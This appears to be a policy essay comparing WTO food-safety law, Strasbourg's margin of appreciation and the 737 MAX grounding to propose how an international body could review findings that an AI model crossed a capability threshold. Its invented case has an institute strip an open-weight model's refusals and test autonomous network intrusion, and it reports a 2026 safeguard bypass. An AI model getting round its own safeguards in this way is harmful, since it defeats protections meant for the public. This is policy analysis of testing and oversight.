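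Born and colleagues reject this. By their account, the ICJ last applied such a margin in 1948, in unusual circumstances, and international courts outside Strasbourg have almost uniformly refused it since. Their deeper objection is that tribunals use the phrase instead of reading the treaty. They argue that if a clause on emergencies or essential security leaves a judgement to the state, a tribunal should respect that judgement because the clause requires it, and only to that extent. They accept that the European Convention's text and setting may justify the margin in Strasbourg, but they see no reason to apply it elsewhere. They object mainly to its use in investment arbitration, where Born often sits as an arbitrator.

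Other scholars read the record differently, though part of the disagreement is about terminology. Cannizzaro (2016), in *Proportionality and Margin of Appreciation in the Whaling Case*, finds that the ICJ applied a margin of appreciation, combined with proportionality review, in its judgment on whaling in the Antarctic. The UN Human Rights Committee officially rejects the doctrine, but Shany (2017), in *All Roads Lead to Strasbourg?*, explores whether it uses substitutes in practice. McGoldrick (2016), in *A Defence of the Margin of Appreciation*, wants the Committee to adopt the doctrine openly.

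Born and colleagues have the better practical advice for a body that doesn't exist yet. The states that create it can write the standard of review into the treaty, as states did for anti-dumping cases at the WTO. Otherwise it could end up with something like the WTO's general rule, which requires panels to make an "objective assessment" and, Guzman thinks, gives little or no guidance on how far to defer. Shany's argument would matter most if negotiators left the question out, and they may well do so, because leaving it out is easier than agreeing on a standard.

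### The 737 MAX in March 2019

In civil aviation, the country that builds an aircraft certifies it, and regulators elsewhere usually defer to its decision. FlightGlobal's *Response to Max crashes will define Boeing* attributes this deference to an assumption that rules and practices in different countries are largely interchangeable. The Air Current reports that in October 2017 the US and China expanded their arrangement so that each could rely on the other's approvals.

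The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) validated it the same month. Under a US-EU agreement, EASA's team concentrated on the new features highlighted to it, such as the engines and the cockpit displays. MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, was also new. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), it was "not adequately highlighted" to the agency as either new or critical. A reviewer that checks only what others point out will miss any problem they overlooked.

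A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive about the fault on 7 November, and EASA endorsed it the same day. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people.

Over the next three days, other regulators stopped deferring to the FAA. On 11 March the FAA told them, in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), that it had no data from which to draw conclusions or act, although it expected to require changes to MCAS by April. China grounded the MAX 8 that day, and EASA suspended MAX flights on 12 March. The FAA's acting head still insisted there was "no basis to order grounding the aircraft", according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019). The FAA added, in a statement carried by World of Aviation, that no other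 authority had given it data that would warrant action. On 13 March Canada banned the aircraft, and so did the FAA, citing new information from the wreckage.

EASA's *Safety Directive* (2019) states that it "cannot be excluded" that similar causes contributed to both crashes. The agency's 2021 report is firmer, citing technical evidence that pointed to similar causes, but the directive better shows how much certainty EASA required when it acted. Neither EASA's notice nor the FAA's cited data from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorders. EASA acted because it couldn't rule out a common fault, whereas the FAA wanted evidence of one before it would act.

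The consequences of a mistake fell largely outside the US. Only 74 of the 387 MAX aircraft worldwide were registered in the US, and both aircraft that crashed belonged to foreign airlines. The case therefore fits the argument about harm abroad, though it doesn't prove that the FAA gave less weight to foreign passengers.

EASA spent more than 20 months on its own review. It told the US authorities that it would not delegate the decision, which City AM's *Boeing 737 Max* lists as one of four conditions. The review found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could have moved the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots, a risk that the original certification should have removed. EASA's pilots also flew failure scenarios in a simulator and got results that differed from those in Boeing's documents, though the differences did not amount to an unsafe condition. EASA still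 relied partly on other regulators' tests to judge one failure case, because the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator.

The agency also changed its normal practice. Its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the US-EU agreement had steadily reduced European involvement in projects the FAA approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said (AIN, *EASA To Strengthen Safety Reviews of U.S.-certified Aircraft*, 2021). Closer review would also apply to Canadian and Brazilian products.

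Outsiders can't easily tell how much deference has returned. The FAA certified the larger MAX 10 in October 2026 (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). In early December, Canada's approval was still some weeks away (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*). The gap proves little, because in 2018, when deference was still the norm, EASA validated the MAX 9 eight months after the FAA had certified it.

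An international AI body would be in a weaker position than EASA was. EASA could close its own airspace, and two crashes had already shown that something was wrong. An AI body will rarely have so clear a warning when a country reports that a model hasn't crossed a capability threshold, and it can't stop people from using a model whose weights are public.

### A rule for when to treat the threshold as crossed

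The FAA and EASA could have agreed on how likely a common fault was and still acted differently, because they may have weighed the two possible mistakes differently. A simple rule separates the probability from the costs. Let P be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, C_needless the cost of halting a model that hasn't, and C_missed the cost of letting through one that has. Halting carries an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_needless, and not halting carries P × C_missed. Halting is the cheaper choice when

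P > C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a needless halt, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5.

These figures are illustrative. Suppose the body puts the probability of a crossing at 0.3 before it sees any report. Of 1,000 such models, 300 would have crossed and 700 would not. An institute that wrongly reports a crossing for 5% of the models that have not crossed will clear 665 of the 700. If it also misses 20% of real crossings, it will clear 60 of the 300. Of the 725 models it clears, 60 (8.3%) will have crossed.

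| Report | Models that crossed and get this report | Models that did not cross and get it | Probability of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crossing, institute misses 20% | 60 of 300 | 665 of 700 | 0.083 |
| No crossing, institute misses 60% | 180 of 300 | 665 of 700 | 0.213 |
| Crossing, 5% false alarms | 240 of 300 | 35 of 700 | 0.873 |
| Crossing, rival with 40% false alarms | 240 of 300 | 280 of 700 | 0.462 |

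At a cut-off of 0.1, the body can rely on a clean report only if the institute misses fewer than about 25% of crossings. It can therefore rely on one from the institute that misses 20%, but not from the one that misses 60%. More review is worthwhile only if it could move the probability of a crossing to the other side of the cut-off. If the body doesn't know whether an institute misses 20% or 60%, reading its record of elicitation might settle the question, and a full retest might be unnecessary.

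A retest helps less if the second team is also poor at detecting crossings. If two independent teams each miss 60% of crossings and both report none, the probability that a crossing occurred is still 0.146. If the second team misses only 20%, the probability falls to 0.054. Both figures assume that the two teams' setups don't share a flaw.

The last row of the table shows the reverse case. A government whose companies compete with the developer reports a crossing, and its institute raises false alarms 40% of the time. The government's report raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.46, which does not change the decision at either cut-off. A body with a cut-off of 0.1 would have halted the model anyway, and one with a cut-off of 0.5 still would not. The report would change the decision only if the cut-off were between 0.3 and 0.46.

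A cut-off of 0.1 also means that, with a starting probability of 0.3, every model stays halted until a good institute clears it. Showing that a report of crossing was careless would only return the probability to 0.3, and the developer would still need positive evidence of no crossing. This amounts to a licensing system, which might surprise states that thought they had agreed to halt models only after a finding of crossing.

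Nobody can yet measure most of the inputs. Estimating a miss rate requires a set of models known to have crossed the capability threshold, and states haven't agreed on what that threshold is. False-alarm rates have the same problem. The starting probability is a judgement, and small changes in it matter. At 0.35 instead of 0.3, even the better institute's clean report leaves a probability of 0.102, just over the line. How to weigh the harm of a missed crossing against the harm of a needless halt is a political choice that testing can't settle. The rule is still useful because it lets two states that disagree about a halt find out whether they disagree about the model, the institute or how to weigh those harms.

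### Matching the two bodies of law to the two kinds of finding

In most WTO disputes over food safety, an exporting country claims that the science doesn't justify another government's decision to keep its product out. A finding of crossing invites the same complaint, since it triggers a halt that the developer's side will call needless. In most of the human rights cases on environmental harm, people living with pollution or noise complain that their government protected them too little. That resembles the complaint against a finding of no crossing, after which a dangerous model may reach the public.

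The match also suits the evidence. A reviewer can check whether the test record supports a finding of crossing, much as a trade panel checks the science behind a ban. For a finding of no crossing, the reviewer has to ask whether the testers looked hard enough. That is a natural question for a court that examines a failure to protect, and McGoldrick notes that the Strasbourg court increasingly considers the quality of the national decision-making process as a whole.

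The trade half fits best when an institute reports that a foreign competitor's model has crossed the threshold. Trade law scrutinizes restrictions because they may protect local firms, and the same motive could be present here. It fits badly when an institute reports that a model from its own country's developer has crossed. That finding goes against the state's commercial interest, which is a reason to believe it and review it lightly, unless the government has some other quarrel with the company. The US shutdown of two American models in June 2026 is even harder to fit, because the people abroad who lost access were customers of companies in the country that imposed the restriction, whereas the food-safety cases are about imports.

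In human rights cases, complainants usually live under the government they are complaining about, so they have at least some political means of changing its policy. Many of the people at risk from a wrongly cleared model would have no such means, which removes one of the main reasons for deferring to national authorities.

The more serious break is over how much latitude to give. By McGoldrick's account, Strasbourg gives states a wide margion on environmental questions and on the steps they take to protect people, and a wider margin generally means less strict review. An international body that copied this would be most lenient with findings of no crossing. But if a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a needless halt, the body should check those findings most closely, particularly when the developer is from the country that made the finding. A wide margin makes sense when elected governments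 are doing their job of sharing out limited resources or balancing competing interests, but whether a model can guide an untrained person through making a nerve agent is a question of fact. The body could therefore ask, as Strasbourg does, how well the authorities investigated, and keep the wide margin for what a government does about a risk once the facts are clear.

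## Reviewing a finding that a model crossed a threshold: the food-safety trade test

The SPS Agreement, the WTO treaty on food safety and on animal and plant health, lets governments restrict imports on health grounds but requires them to give scientific reasons. Trade tribunals have worked since the 1990s on how to check a government's science without redoing it. Much of their method would also work for reviewing a finding that a foreign AI model crossed a capability threshold.

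### What the SPS Agreement requires

Under Article 2.2, a government may restrict trade only as far as protecting life or health requires, and it may not keep a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 requires the restriction to rest on a risk assessment. The assessment must evaluate a food additive or contaminant's potential to harm health, or how likely a pest is to arrive and spread and what damage it would do. A separate provision covers provisional measures when there is too little evidence for an assessment.

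The government doesn't have to do the assessment itself. In *United States – Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from dispute panels, confirmed that it can rely on one by another country or an international organization. On that principle, a country with no AI institute could act on a report from AISI or CAISI.

If a government follows an international food standard, its measure is presumed lawful. Article 3.3 also lets it choose stricter protection. The Appellate Body called this an "autonomous right" in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). A government that uses the right faces no heavier burden of proof, but it still needs a risk assessment.

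Other articles target protectionism. Article 2.3 forbids disguised restrictions on trade and arbitrary discrimination between countries with similar conditions. Under Article 5.5, a government may not protect people much more strictly against one risk than against a comparable one if the difference is arbitrary or unjustifiable and results in discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than the government's chosen level of protection requires.

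### The hormones dispute

In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), the forerunner of today's EU, banned European and imported meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO over six hormones, and in August 1997 a panel ruled for them.

On appeal, the EC argued that the panel should have deferred to its scientific assessment, under the lighter standard of review that panels apply to anti-dumping duties. The Appellate Body refused because governments had written that standard only into the anti-dumping agreement. It also ruled out de novo review, for which it thought panels were "poorly suited". Instead it applied Article 11 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules, which requires panels to make an "objective assessment of the facts", and held that total deference could not produce such an assessment.

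The EC still lost, although the Appellate Body overturned a separate finding of discrimination under Article 5.5. The EC's studies showed that the hormones carried a general risk of cancer but did not address "the particular kind of risk here at stake", which came from residues in the meat of treated cattle. An AI institute could make the same mistake by showing that a model is good at hacking exercises in general when the threshold concerns attacks on company networks.

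The Appellate Body gave panels more detailed instructions ten years later. By then, the EC had commissioned 17 new studies and made its ban on one hormone, oestradiol-17β, permanent. The United States and Canada had kept their retaliatory trade measures in place, and a panel had again found the European science inadequate. The Appellate Body made no finding on the ban itself, but it reversed the panel for choosing the science the panel considered best. It held that a panel should decide whether a risk assessment is "supported by coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence", not whether the assessment is correct.

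### The 2008 test applied to an open-weight model

Suppose states have agreed on a cyber threshold. A model crosses it if it can break into an actively defended company network without human help in at least one in 20 attempts. Once a model crosses the threshold, its developer must stop distributing it and hosting companies must stop offering it.

A developer in country C then publishes the weights of a new model. Country B's institute downloads them, removes the model's refusals through further training, and runs it 50 times against a simulated company network that has no defenders. Nine runs (18%) succeed. Five members of the institute's staff judge that defenders would stop half of such attacks, so the institute halves the rate to 9%. It reports that the model crossed the threshold, and country B asks the international body for a worldwide halt.

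In the hormones case, the Appellate Body held that the complaining country must present enough evidence of a breach before the restricting government has to answer. That order suits a restriction already in force. But Country B is asking everyone else to act, so it should present its evidence first.

**What is the scientific basis?** The body has to establish what evidence the institute relied on. The logs of all 50 runs, the transcripts of the nine successes, the test code and a record of which weights the institute used would be enough. A statement that confidential testing had raised serious concerns would fail, because it gives a reviewer nothing to examine. Papers about AI and hacking in general would also fail, because they don't address the specific finding. The European studies were judged inadequate in 1998 for the same reason.

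**Does it come from a qualified and respected source?** A government may rely on a minority view, but the work must have the "necessary scientific and methodological rigour to be considered reputable science". Suppose four other institutes tested the same model and found that its attacks never succeeded. Country B's institute can still pass if its staff are competent, its methods are recognisable to other testers and it has disclosed how it elicited the attacks. This rule suits capability findings particularly well, because a lone institute may have succeeded by trying harder than the others.

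A report from a company that sells network security and won't reveal its method would fail the test. So would a result in which the model found the answers in a file that the testers had left behind. The test is harder to apply where it relies on the standards of "the relevant scientific community", since evaluators have not yet agreed on methods for long tasks in which a model acts by itself. The word "respected" could also count against a good new institute that nobody has heard of, so the body would do better to judge the work than the institute's reputation.

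**Is the reasoning objective and coherent?** The reviewer asks whether the conclusions "find sufficient support in the scientific evidence relied upon". Country C might object that the institute removed the model's refusals, which the developer's licence forbids. The European risk assessment similarly counted the danger from farmers who misplaced hormone implants or gave the wrong dose. The Appellate Body held that the 2008 panel was wrong to leave that evidence out of its analysis. A risk assessment may cover misuse, because it concerns "risk in human societies as they actually exist". People who download a model can remove its refusals, so the institute was right to test it without them.

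The nine transcripts support the figure of 18% reasonably well, although with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 31%. The weakest part of the finding is the inference from a network without defenders to a network with them. No run tested that inference, and the institute relied on its staff's opinion instead.

### Expert judgement inside a finding

A dispute over apples offers the best guidance on such gaps. Australia had kept out New Zealand's apples for about ninety years (Lewis, 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years*). It feared they would bring in fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees, and a small insect pest. Its assessors divided importation into eight steps, estimated a probability for each and combined the estimates. Where they considered the science uncertain, a team of six used its own judgement.

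A panel found that the evidence did not support the estimates for four of the eight steps. Australia appealed, arguing that the panel should have asked only whether each intermediate judgement fell "within a range that could be considered legitimate" by scientists. In *Australia – Apples* (2010), the Appellate Body disagreed. It held that this looser standard applies to the science an assessor relies on, but that the assessor's own reasoning, including expert judgement, has to be objective and coherent at the intermediate steps as well as at the end. Australia had given no separate reasons for its overall conclusion, so a panel barred from examining the steps would have had "virtually no basis" for a review.

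Australia's version would have been too generous, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an assessment multiplies four probabilities, and a respectable scientist could defend any value from 0.3 to 0.6 for each. An assessor who takes the middle of every range gets 0.45⁴, or 4.1%. One who takes the top of every range gets 0.6⁴, or 13%. Each of the second assessor's choices is legitimate by itself, but together they make the result about three times as high.

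Small probabilities can mislead in a similar way. Australia's assessors gave events of "negligible" likelihood a range from zero to one in a million, and the panel rejected that choice too. If traders shipped 100 million apples a year, then at the range's midpoint of one in two million, we would expect 50 "negligible" events every year.

The Appellate Body accepted that assessors may use expert judgement, but said this judgement "must be reasoned and explained". Assessors have to document where they used judgement and how they reached it. The Appellate Body also upheld the panel's criticism that Australia's team had turned to judgement where evidence was available. Flaws in an assessment can add up, so a panel doesn't have to show that any one of them would invalidate the assessment on its own.

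In the invented case, the finding depends on the staff's estimate that defenders would stop half of the attacks. It holds if at least 28% of the successful attacks would get past defenders (5% divided by 18%). If defenders would stop 80% of them, the success rate falls to 3.6%, and the model has not crossed the threshold. Even if the estimate of one half is right, a true success rate at the bottom of the confidence interval would leave the model just under the threshold, at 4.3%.

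A report that gives the estimate without an explanation therefore fails. It could have passed if the institute had recorded which of the nine attacks set off alarms and how long a security team would have had to respond. Records of how real companies handled similar intrusions would have helped too. It would also have helped to ask the five staff members for separate estimates before they discussed the question, and to publish the spread. If the simulated network logged its alarms and nobody looked at the logs, the institute could have checked them instead of guessing.

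The reviewer shouldn't replace the institute's estimate of one half with its own, since that would make the reviewer the risk assessor. It should send the finding back and ask the institute to justify the estimate or run the test with defenders.

### Whether the finding supports a halt

Under the last part of the 2008 test, the results must "sufficiently warrant" the measure, meaning that they reasonably support it. In country B's case, the states have already settled much of this by agreeing that crossing the threshold requires a halt, so the duty applies if the finding stands. This part of the test would matter more under a treaty that left the choice of measure open, or if country B wanted something beyond the agreed halt, such as a ban on all of the developer's models, which nine successful attacks by one model would not support.

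If the choice of measure were open, the body would have to consider what a halt could still achieve. A halt can't recall copies people have already downloaded, but it could keep the model from attackers who lack the hardware to run it themselves and depend on a hosting company. The case for a halt would be much weaker if equally capable models were already free to download.

Country C might also propose something milder, such as letting hosting companies offer the model if they monitor its use. The Appellate Body wants panels to be less deferential when they judge such alternatives. In the apples ruling, quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Australia – Apples* (2010), it called the panel's caution about de novo review "misplaced" when the panel was judging New Zealand's proposed alternatives. Caution is right for reviewing a national risk assessment, but a panel has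 to decide for itself whether an alternative would give enough protection. An AI body that deferred heavily on findings would therefore still need its own technical staff to compare remedies.

The Appellate Body has warned against treating its 2008 test as a series of mechanical steps. It looks for a rational relationship between the evidence, the assessment and the measure. A reviewer who found a serious gap between any two of these early on could reasonably end the review there.

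### How to spot protectionism

Country B may have an AI company that competes with the developer in country C. Article 5.5 is about how country B treats comparable models, which a reviewer can observe even though it can't observe motives.

The body could ask for the results of the same test on country B's own models. If one of them broke into the network 15 times in 50 and its developer faced no finding, country B would have to explain why it treated the two models differently. It might say that its developer keeps the weights private and can cut off an attacker's account, while nobody can withdraw published weights. That difference affects the risk, but the agreed threshold concerns what a model can do, so by the same reasoning both models have crossed it. If the states think private weights should count, they need to rewrite the threshold.

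The effort spent on testing matters as well as the scores. An institute could spend two months eliciting the capabilities of foreign models and two days on domestic ones. Every threshold crossing it reported might be accurate, but the overall pattern would still be unfair. The elicitation records would show the difference. Another warning sign would be an exemption unrelated to the danger, for instance if country B let its own companies keep selling services built on the same weights.

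Evidence of protectionism doesn't make a finding false. If the science is sound but country B treats foreign models more harshly than its own, the body should accept the finding and require country B to test its own models the same way. Rejecting the finding would punish country B but leave a dangerous model in use.

### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not determine its users' nationalities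 in time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

The order cited national security authorities, but Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department later lifted the controls without explaining them. The public therefore has to rely on accounts from the company and officials, who describe the problem differently.

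Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration it reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Chow (2026) also reported at the time, in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, that officials had found ways around the safeguards.

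An unnamed senior official gave a different emphasis in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release and said its dealings with the government had created a lack of trust.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) says this followed a review of national security concerns. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments.

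The SPS Agreement does not cover export controls on software, and there was no agreed capability threshold. Judged on its published reasons, though, the order would fail the agreement's test at the start, because a reviewer could not identify its scientific basis. The government may have had good evidence that it kept secret, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, so outsiders could not tell which account was closer to the truth.

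The explanations that did emerge would raise problems at later stages of the test. A complaint of recklessness concerns a company's conduct, so no evaluation of a model could confirm or refute it. If Anthropic is right that other models had the same ability, the government treated similar risks differently. Limiting the order to foreign nationals makes sense if the government feared that foreign governments would use the models, but less sense if it feared ordinary crime, since an American could use the same technique.

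A short public statement would have cleared up much of this. It could have named the version tested, described what the model did once its safeguards were bypassed, and compared the result with other models, without revealing the bypass technique. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

### Who sets the level of protection

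SPS law separates scientific findings from a government's decision about how much risk to accept. The Appellate Body calls choosing a level of protection the "prerogative" of each WTO member. The EC, for example, chose to allow no avoidable risk from the hormone it had banned permanently. A government's chosen level of protection can affect how assessors work, because a government that wants more protection may need research that the makers of the international standard never did. But the chosen level must not affect the rigor of the assessment or its conclusions.

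In the invented case, the agreed level is one success in 20 attempts. Country B's staff might have said that defenders would stop half of the attacks because they believed it. Or they might have believed the true figure was nearer 80% and said half to be safe. In that case, the institute would have built its own level of protection into a statement of fact, where the other states could not see it. The institute should report its best estimate with the uncertainty around it, and leave the caution to the rule that the states agreed on.

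The states should set that rule jointly. Under the SPS Agreement, an importing country can set its own level of protection because that level protects people in its own territory. Foreign exporters lose sales, but other countries can still buy the beef. A worldwide halt would impose country B's level on people in country C and everywhere else, who may want the model and accept the risk.

A rule like Article 3.3 could still let country B apply a stricter level than the treaty's and ban the model within its borders, as long as it had a proper assessment. Country B would no doubt reply that a national ban on downloadable weights is easy to evade and that its people need a global one. That is a good argument for a stricter shared threshold, and country B should make it to the other states, but it doesn't justify overstating the institute's finding.

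If the states leave the level of protection unclear, someone else will end up setting it. A WTO member may not define its level so vaguely that nobody can apply the rules that depend on it. Under that rule, the Seoul summit's phrase "meaningfully assist" would probably need a number or a worked example.

A shared threshold causes another problem that trade panels can usually avoid. Suppose country C's institute tests the same model, reports no crossing and also gives coherent reasons based on respectable science. Both reports could pass the 2008 test. The hormones dispute involved a similar disagreement. The EC held that there was no safe level of oestradiol-17β, while the United States and Canada held that there was one and that residues in meat fell below it. One of the panel's experts thought the evidence had demonstrated neither position. WTO members can tolerate such a disagreement because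 each can keep its own rules on beef. A body deciding whether to halt a model everywhere needs a single answer, so it would have to add a rule for ties or investigate further.

### Does SPS law support precaution about AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use SPS case law to help defend precautionary rules for AI. Their main concern is that AI could cause human extinction. The precautionary principle holds that scientific uncertainty doesn't justify delay when the harm may be serious and irreversible. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists.

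The trade rulings give them some support. The Appellate Body has accepted that responsible governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources", especially when a risk threatens life and seems imminent. Under the same approach, a government that restricted a dangerous model would not lose a dispute merely because most experts were less worried.

But the same rulings are a poor basis for an obligation to regulate. The Appellate Body states that WTO members may take protective measures but are not required to. It also excludes "theoretical uncertainty" from the risks that can justify a measure, and it requires an assessment to be specific about the harm and its cause. In 1998 it declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become part of general international law, saying that doing so was unnecessary and "probably imprudent".

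At least under trade law, Druzin and colleagues' argument is therefore weakest for the broad threat that worries them most. It is stronger for a finding that a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing. Country B's nine successful attacks are specific, and a reviewer can examine them. If the institute corrects its estimate of what defenders would stop, country B could rely on the finding even if every other institute still doubted it.

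## How trade panels have applied their test

Governments have usually lost under the 2008 test, even though it seems to leave them plenty of room by requiring only that respectable science and coherent reasoning support the risk assessment. In *The Changing Faces of Deference under the WTO SPS and TBT Agreements*, Rovnov (2025) finds that panels tend to examine risk assessments very closely, in a way that sometimes resembles de novo review, and that this "invariably leads to findings of violation".

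Panels applied the same standard in disputes under the TBT Agreement, the WTO treaty on technical rules such as packaging requirements, but with very different results. Rovnov notes that Australia won on the essential issues in the dispute over its plain packaging for tobacco, as did the EU in the dispute over its biofuel rules.

The most likely explanation is that the two treaties treat gaps in the evidence differently. Under the SPS Agreement, a government must have a risk assessment, so a complaining country can win by finding a gap in it. Under the TBT Agreement, the complaining country must show that a rule restricts trade more than necessary, so a gap in the evidence usually weakens its own case. Downes (2015), in *Worth Shopping Around?*, reports a common fear that governments would relabel food-safety measures as technical rules to escape the science requirements. An AI treaty with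 a nominally deferential standard of review could still produce strict results if it required the institute to fill every gap in the evidence.

Governments' record of losses also makes panels look stricter than they are. Only about a fifth of disputes under the two agreements have reached a ruling, and a government with strong scientific evidence is less likely to face a challenge. Hoekman and Trachtman (*Continued suspense*, 2010) read the 2008 ruling as leaving governments "great leeway". Prévost (*Disciplining Health Regulations*, 2024) thinks that the early panels were intrusive and that the Appellate Body then took a more realistic view of what science can settle.

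These are some of the main rulings:

| Dispute | Measure | Outcome | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormones, 1998 | European ban on hormone-treated beef | Violation | Studies did not address residues in meat |
| Australian salmon, 1998 | Ban on uncooked Canadian salmon | Violation | No proper estimate of how likely disease was to enter |
| Japanese fruit testing, 1999 | Separate pest-treatment tests for each variety | Violation | No evidence that varieties needed separate tests |
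| Japanese apples, 2003 | Orchard inspections and buffer zones | Violation | Restrictions far out of proportion to a negligible risk |
| Biotech crops, 2006 | National bans in several European countries | Violation | Bans did not rest on risk assessments |
| Hormones, 2008 | Permanent European ban on one hormone | No finding on the ban | Appellate Body faulted the panel instead |
| Australian apples, 2010 | Conditions on New Zealand apples | Violation | Evidence did not support key estimates |
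| Indian poultry, 2015 | Bans on poultry from countries with bird flu | Violation | No risk assessment behind the bans |
| Korean food imports, 2019 | Bans and extra tests after Fukushima | Panel's main findings reversed | Panel checked only part of Korea's level of protection |
| Costa Rican avocados, 2022 | Restrictions on Mexican avocados | Violation | Risk assessments lacked adequate scientific support |

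Most of the faults are basic. India had given other governments a document titled "India's Risk Assessment on Avian Influenza", listed among the exhibits in the WTO Appellate Body's *India* (2015), but it was not a risk assessment. A fairly light review would have caught that, and probably also that the European studies addressed the wrong question. Only the Australian apples case clearly needed a reviewer to go through the estimates step by step.

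### Japan's apples and the importing country's view

Japan allowed imports of American apples only under strict conditions because it feared fire blight, the same disease that Australia feared from New Zealand. Inspectors had to visit each orchard at least three times a year, and if they found the disease within 500 metres, none of the orchard's apples could go to Japan. The panel found that ripe apples without symptoms were unlikely to be infected, and that no experiment had established how the disease would spread from an imported apple to a Japanese tree. It called the restrictions "clearly disproportionate" to a negligible risk.

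In *Japan – Apples* (2003), Japan asked the WTO Appellate Body for a "certain degree of discretion" in choosing and weighing the evidence. Fire blight had crossed oceans before and nobody knew how, so Japan thought it prudent not to rely on studies that seemed to show the fruit did not spread it. The Appellate Body refused, holding that a panel may take its own experts' views into account and does not have to give precedence to the importing country's approach to the evidence.

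This is hard to reconcile with the 2008 ruling, in which the Appellate Body reversed a panel for choosing the science the panel thought best, unless what matters is how much respectable evidence supports the government. Japan relied on a general history and an unsolved puzzle, while the panel had two centuries of studies and practical experience in front of it. Japan would probably have lost under the 2008 test as well.

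A national institute could make Japan's argument about AI by saying that models have surprised testers before, that nobody fully understands why, and that it is therefore prudent to report that a model crossed the threshold even though it failed the tests. Past surprises don't show that this model crossed the threshold, but they are a good reason for states to set a lower one or pay for more testing.

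Japan also argued that infected apples might be imported because of a packing mistake or smuggling. The WTO Appellate Body agreed that governments may consider such failures, but held that whoever asserts a fact has to prove it. In the invented cyber case, country B's institute proved that users could remove the model's refusals by removing them itself. If country C replied that hosting companies would detect and block the attacks, country C would have to supply evidence for that.

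### Experts who review their own work

WTO panels have no scientific staff and often consult outside experts. In the second hormones dispute, two of these experts, Drs Boisseau and Boobis, had been directly involved in evaluations by an international committee on food additives that supported the international standard for oestradiol-17β. The European risk assessment had questioned the validity of those evaluations and expressly declined to follow them, so the panel was asking two scientists for advice on a criticism of their own work. The WTO Appellate Body held that consulting them was improper.

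The problem was that the two experts' earlier work overlapped with what the parties disputed. *Independence of Experts and Standards for Evaluation of Scientific Evidence under the SPS Agreement* (2017) explains that, under the WTO's conduct rules, an expert's institutional affiliation, including their employer, may also cast doubt on their independence. Korea later objected to two of the experts in its own dispute with Japan.

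Suppose country C argues that the simulated network in country B's test is a poor stand-in for a real company's network. The people who designed the simulation should not advise the international body on that question, even if they work for a third country's institute and have no stake in either developer. They could more easily advise on a different question, such as whether one run in the logs really succeeded.

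Strictly excluding designers would leave the body short of expertise, because few people can judge a frontier evaluation and many of them helped build the existing ones. The designers may also know things nobody else does, such as a fault in the setup that doesn't show in the scores. The body should therefore question designers as witnesses, with both countries present, and take its advice from other people. It could also ask the institutes to keep a few good evaluators out of the design of shared tests, so that some can advise on them later.

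### Korea's level of protection

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Korea required extra tests on Japanese food. It banned certain fish in 2012 and imposed a wider ban in 2013. Japan proposed a simpler rule under which Korea would test for radioactive caesium and admit any food below 100 becquerels per kilogram, a measure of radioactivity. Japan calculated that Korean consumers would then receive at most 0.94 millisieverts of radiation a year from food, below Korea's ceiling of 1 millisievert.

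Besides the ceiling, the level of protection that Korea described included keeping radioactivity in food at the levels found in the ordinary environment and "as low as reasonably achievable". The panel accepted this description but then checked Japan's proposal almost entirely against the ceiling. It found that consumers would stay below 1 millisievert even if all their food came from Japan, and ruled against most of Korea's restrictions.

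In *Korea – Radionuclides* (2019), the WTO Appellate Body reversed that ruling. Once the panel had accepted all of Korea's description, it had to check the proposal against every part or explain why some parts did not count. Brewster and Fischer describe Korea's victory as procedural, and the Appellate Body did not reject the panel's figures on contamination or diet. SeafoodSource's *WTO Appellate Body upholds Korean restrictions on Japanese food imports* reports that the Appellate Body also found that the panel should have considered conditions in Japan that might contaminate food, as well as the contamination already measured.

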